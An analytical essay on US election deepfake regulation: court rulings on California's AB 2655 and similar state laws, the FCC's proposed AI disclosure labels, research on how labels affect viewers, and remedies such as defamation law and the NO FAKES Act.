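Mendez ruled for X and Rumble from the bench on August 5, 2025. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) sets out his reasoning. X and Rumble are clearly online platforms and their users supply the posts, so Section 230 blocked AB 2655 if the law treated the companies as publishers of those posts. Mendez held that it did, because publishers decide whether to take material down, and adding a label resembles editing in that it changes how a post appears. The reporting system existed to support the removal and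 labeling duties, so Section 230 blocked it too.

Another reason he gave for rejecting the reporting system was that a different clause of Section 230 protects platforms that provide technical means of restricting objectionable material, and AB 2655 would have penalized a platform whose reporting tool did not satisfy the state. This reasoning looks weaker, because the clause protects companies from liability for providing such a tool, while AB 2655 created liability for not providing a good enough one.

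The ruling also matched Westling's prediction about platforms, though it did not draw on him. Mendez agreed with X and Rumble that the law would lead platforms to "censor too much to avoid liability". A platform that left a video up risked a lawsuit, but the law had no penalty for removing too much. At least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, and the undefined term "elected official" could cover several hundred thousand people nationwide. To judge reported videos, a platform would have to know what each of these people had really said. Rumble receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day, relies on human reviewers and told the court that it knows of no software that can identify materially deceptive content.

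These were forecasts, mainly from companies and groups that opposed the law. California could reply that a platform that makes an honest mistake is not reckless, and that the worst outcome of a suit was a court order. But even a platform that expects to win has a reason to delete a post rather than defend it in court, because many users' posts would be worth less to the company than a day of its lawyers' time. The American Civil Liberties Union, which does not run a platform, gave legislators the same warning before they passed the bill.

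The evidence that AB 2655 silenced individual users is weaker. Rickert said the law kept her from reposting the Harris video and from sharing AI images of Donald Trump's arrest. But the law imposed duties on platforms and no penalties on users, so at most she risked having a post labeled or removed.

On August 20, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) entered a judgment barring California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble, without deciding whether the law violated the First Amendment. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other online service that Section 230 covers. In an August 28 order, Mendez (2025) also left the satirists' free speech claims undecided. That order ends if an appeals court vacates the Section 230 judgment, so the constitutional question could return.

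#### California's appeal

California appealed on September 19, 2025, and filed its opening brief with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in January 2026. The plaintiffs answered in March. In their briefs, the two sides argue over AB 2655. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

According to X Corp., the state argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no choice about content that meets the definition. The state also argues that platforms only have to respond to reports, not monitor their sites, and that their duty is to obey a statute. X replies that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's choice, and that platforms would have to look for copies of anything they removed. If a duty to obey the law were enough to avoid Section 230, no state statute could conflict with it.

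X has the stronger argument. The Ninth Circuit held in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) that penalizing a company for failing to remove content treats it as the content's publisher, and AB 2655, as California describes it, imposes that kind of penalty.

The plaintiffs also ask the appeals court to uphold the result on First Amendment grounds if necessary. On harm, Alliance Defending Freedom cites the plaintiffs' expert Christopher Lucas, who reviewed studies and found that deepfakes had small or statistically insignificant effects on beliefs and political attitudes compared with false text. Westling's argument depends on this comparison, which the experiment with the fake Pelosi speech did not make. Lucas was a witness for one side, but California's own expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited.

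### Hawaii, Texas and Minnesota

Courts have so far usually found election deepfake laws too broad or unnecessary, according to the Free Speech Center. Hawaii's Act 191 is the closest parallel to AB 2839. It banned distributing materially deceptive media with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote, unless the media carried a disclaimer. The ban ran from February of each election year until the general election, more than twice as long as California's 120 days. A federal judge struck it down on January 30, 2026, in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. Alliance Defending Freedom cites that decision and Mendez's to argue that states have less restrictive ways to deal with deepfakes. The Babylon Bee was a plaintiff in both cases, so the decisions are not fully independent, and neither comes from an appeals court.

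In the 2024 case *Ex parte Stafford*, Texas's highest criminal court struck down an older offense of misrepresenting who sent a campaign message. The decision did not strike down the state's deepfake ban, which is a separate provision in the same section of the election code.

Kohls was less successful in Minnesota, where it is a crime to share a deepfake near an election without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued on September 27, 2024, ten days after the California suit. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. She held that Kohls could not challenge the law because labeling his videos as parody put them outside it, and that Franson had waited too long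 to ask for emergency relief. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Mendez thought the Harris video could pass as real, but the Minnesota judge thought a reasonable viewer would recognize it as parody. The statutes differ, but both depend on what a reasonable person would believe. The disagreement lends some support to Westling's colleague Kristian Stout, who complains that nobody can draw the line between parody and deception in advance.

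## Disclosure labels and narrower remedies

Disclosure labels are the only kind of election deepfake rule that Westling has analyzed in detail, and he was more open to them than to bans or platform liability. Most states have also chosen labels. He and other critics also favor narrower remedies, including public education and existing law. A convincing fake released two days before a vote is a hard case for all of these approaches.

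### Westling's comments on the FCC proposal

In July 2024 the FCC voted 3–2 along party lines to propose a rule that would have required labels on radio and television political ads containing AI-generated content, without banning any ad. As the law firm Pillsbury explained, stations would have to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained such content. If it did, the station would air a notice just before or during the ad and record the AI use in its political file.

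Westling filed comments on September 17 on his own behalf, not the AAF's. He granted that a general transparency rule "raises few concerns in isolation" and that labels could benefit Americans. His main objection was that the FCC has no authority over online advertising. He argued that viewers used to AI notices on television would assume that ads without one are authentic, and so trust unlabeled ads on YouTube. They would also trust unlabeled posts that are not ads. Donald Trump had recently shared an AI image in which Taylor Swift seemed to endorse him, and it came from an ordinary Twitter user's post, which no advertising rule would cover.

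He also objected that stations would have to question advertisers, store the answers and perhaps pay for mistakes, while the internet companies competing for the same money would not. If a label also made a television ad less valuable, campaigns would have another reason to move their spending online.

Both objections concern confusion and cost. Westling does not mention the First Amendment in these comments, and neither objection would make the rule unconstitutional. He asked the FCC to act only if it had the authority, and only together with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign finance. He also wanted the rule to define the covered content as clearly as possible, keep paperwork light, and spare stations significant penalties if they did not know an ad used AI.

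The confusion argument is plausible, but Westling cites no experiment that tests it. Working with the FEC would solve less of the problem than he implies, because its disclaimer rules do not cover ads about state candidates or ballot measures.

### The case for the rule and its present status

Brendan Carr, then one of the FCC's two Republican commissioners, had made the same argument about confusion in July. The Center for American Progress (2024), in its *Comment In the Matter of Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, replied that there was already a mismatch because online platforms required labels that television did not. Google had required them on synthetic election ads since November 2023 and Meta since January 2024, so an ad that needed a label on YouTube or Facebook could run on television without one. The think tank added that stations already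 had staff and procedures for political ads, and that networks such as ABC already required advertisers to disclose dramatizations.

Westling does not discuss the Google and Meta policies in his comments. These policies weaken his argument about paid ads on the largest platforms, but not his point about ordinary posts like the Swift image.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in its *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024), supported the FCC's proposed rule but thought the notice too vague, because the same words would cover an AI-generated jingle and a deepfake of an opponent. An advertiser could also exploit the notice by pairing a true statement with AI content, so that viewers doubted both. EPIC wanted notices to specify what AI had made, such as a depiction of a candidate. It also asked the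 FCC to restrict knowingly deceptive AI broadcasts, as it already restricts hoaxes about crimes and catastrophes.

A label that says only "AI Generated" does not tell viewers which parts of an ad are invented. Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* describes a 2026 attack ad in which a convincing AI version of James Talarico reads what were apparently his own old tweets and adds invented approving remarks such as "so true". The only sign of fabrication was a small "AI Generated" notice in one corner.

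The FCC has not adopted the rule. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the agency, objected to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour" in his *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024). The FEC also declined to write a rule, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, so neither agency backs the joint approach Westling wanted. In December 2025 the president directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* (2025) covers the states' opposition. It is unclear how a standard for AI models would affect state labels for political ads.

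### What labels do to viewers

New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested Michigan's and Florida's AI labels for political ads in 2024. Scott Brennen, who led the work, described the design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants saw two ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races. Each ad carried one state's label or none, and seemed to come from a Republican, a Democrat or a candidate with no clear party. Participants then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, the study had about a thousand participants, and as many as 37 percent did not recall seeing any wording about AI.

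The labels slightly lowered viewers' ratings of candidates who used AI. Ratings fell for nonpartisan candidates and those of the viewer's own party, while ratings of the other party's candidates were already low. In attack ads, a label lowered the attacker's rating but did not improve the target's. Labels might therefore deter campaigns from using deepfakes without helping the people targeted. But viewers rated the attacker and target about equally when an ad had no label, so the ads may have done little damage for a label to repair.

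The wording of the labels also affected how people interpreted them. Florida's label names generative AI. Michigan's describes the video as "manipulated by technical means" without mentioning AI, and people who saw it tended to assume ordinary video editing. Brennen has since come close to Westling's view that the technology is the wrong target. He told Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, that it should not matter whether a deceptive ad used AI, Photoshop or an actor.

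A newer experiment suggests that labels also penalize honest ads. *Disclosed but Not Understood* (AAPC Foundation, 2026), presented in March 2026 by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, tested two versions of a mock mayoral ad with the same script, one made without AI and one that used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Campaigns and Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reported that approval fell sharply when the notice appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Viewers trusted the ad less when the notice was in large type, and many missed it when the type was small. The consultants have an interest in lighter rules, and the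 article gives neither a sample size nor the size of the drop, but the NYU results point the same way.

Distrusting an ad's sponsor is different from rejecting its message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling people that AI had written them made no significant difference. This is only indirect evidence about deepfakes, because an argument is just as strong if AI wrote it, but a video of a bribe proves nothing once the viewer knows it is fake.

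Regulators could at least make labels harder to miss. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* covers an industry test with 900 people. A notice in the first three seconds raised awareness of AI by 28 percent, and one that ran throughout raised it by 36 percent. Viewers liked an icon best, but it was the least effective. The test apparently used commercial ads, so its finding that labels did not hurt ad performance may not apply to political ads.

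Labels are rare outside the laboratory. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran AI detectors on text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. AI content rose significantly, and campaigns frequently did not disclose it. Candidates in states with deepfake laws used modestly less AI in federal races, but not in state or municipal ones. Most state laws require labels only on deceptive content, so an AI-written biography needs none, and the lack of disclosure does not show that campaigns broke the law. The findings do suggest that voters cannot treat a missing label as proof of authenticity, which was Westling's worry.

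### Label laws in California and Arizona

California's AB 2355 became law alongside the two statutes Mendez ruled against, but his rulings do not affect it. *Political Media*, WashU Law's list of state laws, dates it to January 1, 2025. The law applies to political committees, which are people or groups that raise or spend more than a set amount on campaigns. A committee must disclose in its ads any use of realistic AI-generated or substantially altered images, audio or video. The state's campaign finance regulator enforces the rule.

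Arizona's SB 1359, also from 2024, applies to more speakers than California's AB 2355 but to less content. Anyone who creates or sponsors a deepfake of a candidate and distributes it within 90 days of an election must label it clearly if they know it is deceptive and fraudulent. This would include a private citizen who forges a candidate's confession, whom AB 2355 would not cover. But a campaign ad with a realistic but invented street scene would need a label only in California, because SB 1359 is limited to deepfakes of candidates.

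Neither law would do much about an anonymous fake released two days before a vote, because someone trying to deceive voters has no reason to label the deception. AB 2355 works better against a registered committee, which the regulator can identify and fine, though any fine would come after the election. It is unclear whether Michigan's label law has deterred deceptive ads. Only one candidate had used it by July 2026, Jackson reported. A Republican co-sponsor credits the law with keeping the state's AI ads to obvious satire, but nobody knows what campaigns would have made without it.

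#### Why a label can be unconstitutional

A label law is easier to defend than a ban because people can still publish what they like, but the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* warned that label laws might not survive a legal challenge. The later rulings against AB 2839's parody label and Hawaii's law do not settle whether a standalone label law like AB 2355 is valid, because both labels were part of bans.

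California would probably compare its label to the sponsor notices that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*. Courts require only that such notices have a substantial relation to an important government interest, which is an easier test to meet than strict scrutiny. A challenger would cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court ruled against notices that California required pregnancy clinics to display. The Court objected, among other things, that a clinic with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have to surround those two words with a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

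AB 2355's notice is much shorter and applies to committees that already have to identify themselves. The consultants' experiment might be the challenger's best evidence. If an AI notice makes people distrust an ad that contains no AI, the notice does more than state a neutral fact. A state could answer that voters ought to distrust a deceptive ad. That answer works well for Arizona's law, but not for California's when it is applied to a harmless street scene.

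### Public education

Public education, Westling's own main remedy, restricts no speech.

Education must come earlier to help voters with a fake released two days before the vote. It might make them hesitate before believing or sharing the video, but constant vigilance is tiring, as political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios. In the last days of a campaign, voters also need a quick, trusted answer about whether a particular video is real, which education can't provide.

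### Existing law

The argument that existing law is enough comes mainly from Mendez and other critics of the state statutes. Westling and Duan's 2019 advice to go after the person who made a fake is consistent with that argument.

Defamation law suits the clearest cases. A forger knows the video is false, so the candidate can meet the hardest part of the test for public figures. But she has to find the forger first, and courts rarely order speech taken down before a trial. A threat to sue can work faster. A television station can be liable for defamation in an ad bought by an outside group, so a lawyer's letter may persuade it to drop the ad the same day. This does not work if the opposing candidate bought the ad. Broadcast Law Blog explains that federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, and that the Supreme Court has therefore made stations immune from liability for them. Online,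 a threat to sue puts much less pressure on platforms, because Section 230 shields them from most liability for what their users post.

Other laws cover parts of the problem. Federal candidates and their agents may not fraudulently pretend to speak for another candidate to damage that candidate, though this ban does not apply to activists unconnected to a candidate. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, candidates in Montana and Virginia can sue over unauthorized AI imitations much as they would over trademark or copyright infringement, but some states exempt political campaigns from such laws. Goldberg finds that state laws against candidates misrepresenting themselves only partly overlap with the new deepfake laws.

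The fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire were close to the hard case, reaching thousands of voters on January 21, 2024, two days before the primary. The state attorney general's office warned the public the next day that the voice appeared to be artificial. In September, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a law against faking caller ID. A jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate in June 2025. Only the warning could help voters before the primary. It was also easy to make, because Biden could deny the recording and was unlikely to want Democrats to stay home. A fake recording of a private conversation would be harder to disprove in a day.

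Existing law can also become weaker. Federal law bans most robocalls to cellphones without consent. In *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, Swenson (October 2026) reported that the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to exempt political calls, including those with AI voices, from the ban.

Arizona's HB 2394, designed for this problem, lets a candidate ask a court to declare that a recording is a digital impersonation. The declaration could give voters an authoritative correction without removing the recording, but only if the court ruled before they voted. Westling has not proposed this remedy.

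### Liability only for those who know

Westling has returned several times to the idea that the law should punish people who know what they are distributing. He drew on it when he asked the FCC to spare stations that did not know an ad used AI. He defended it most fully in his 2020 essay on the EARN IT Act, the Senate bill on child sexual abuse material. He has not proposed it as a rule for election deepfakes.

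Under the law he was defending, a platform had to remove and report abuse material once someone identified it, but was not liable for material it did not know about. The bill would have lowered the standard to recklessness, which Westling explained by quoting the Model Penal Code: "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". He argued that plaintiffs would then cite a platform's weak detection tools as proof of recklessness. He asked whether a company would have to investigate everything posted from a public library's internet address because one of the library's hundreds of daily users had posted something illegal.

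A knowledge standard is harder to apply to deepfakes than to abuse material. A moderator can usually recognize abuse material on sight but may not be able to tell whether a candidate really said something, and a complaint establishes only that someone objects.

Westling and Barbara Batycka addressed that problem in *The Pros and Cons of the NO FAKES Act*, an American Action Forum analysis of the bill's 2024 version. The bill would give people a federal intellectual property right in their voice and likeness. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, so the bill would avoid the obstacle that stopped AB 2655. A person would be liable only if they had been notified, or had willfully avoided learning, that the material was an unauthorized digital replica. Platforms would avoid liability if they removed reported material as soon as technically and practically feasible.

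Westling and Batycka thought the bill would give people strong protection, but they worried that its exemptions were vague and asked Congress to clarify them. They warned that a public figure could report a lawful parody and the platform might remove it without checking. This warning qualifies the argument in the EARN IT essay. A knowledge standard protects a platform that doesn't know about the content, but if a complaint is enough to create a risk of liability, the platform still has a reason to remove lawful content.

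The sponsors introduced a revised version in May 2026. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas and add a counter-notice that lets users contest removals. The bill had not passed by July. That month, the Cato Institute objected that a removal notice amounts to "one person's word" and that platforms would also have to filter out other copies. A platform that failed to filter them could owe $25,000 per work.

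Of all these remedies, a removal notice has the best chance of stopping a convincing fake within two days. The candidate would report it, and most platforms would probably take it down before the vote. But a candidate caught on a genuine recording could send the same notice, claiming it was fake. The user who posted the recording could file a counter-notice, but under the rules that the law firm Manatt describes in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the platform would have to wait at least 14 days before restoring it, which would be after the election.
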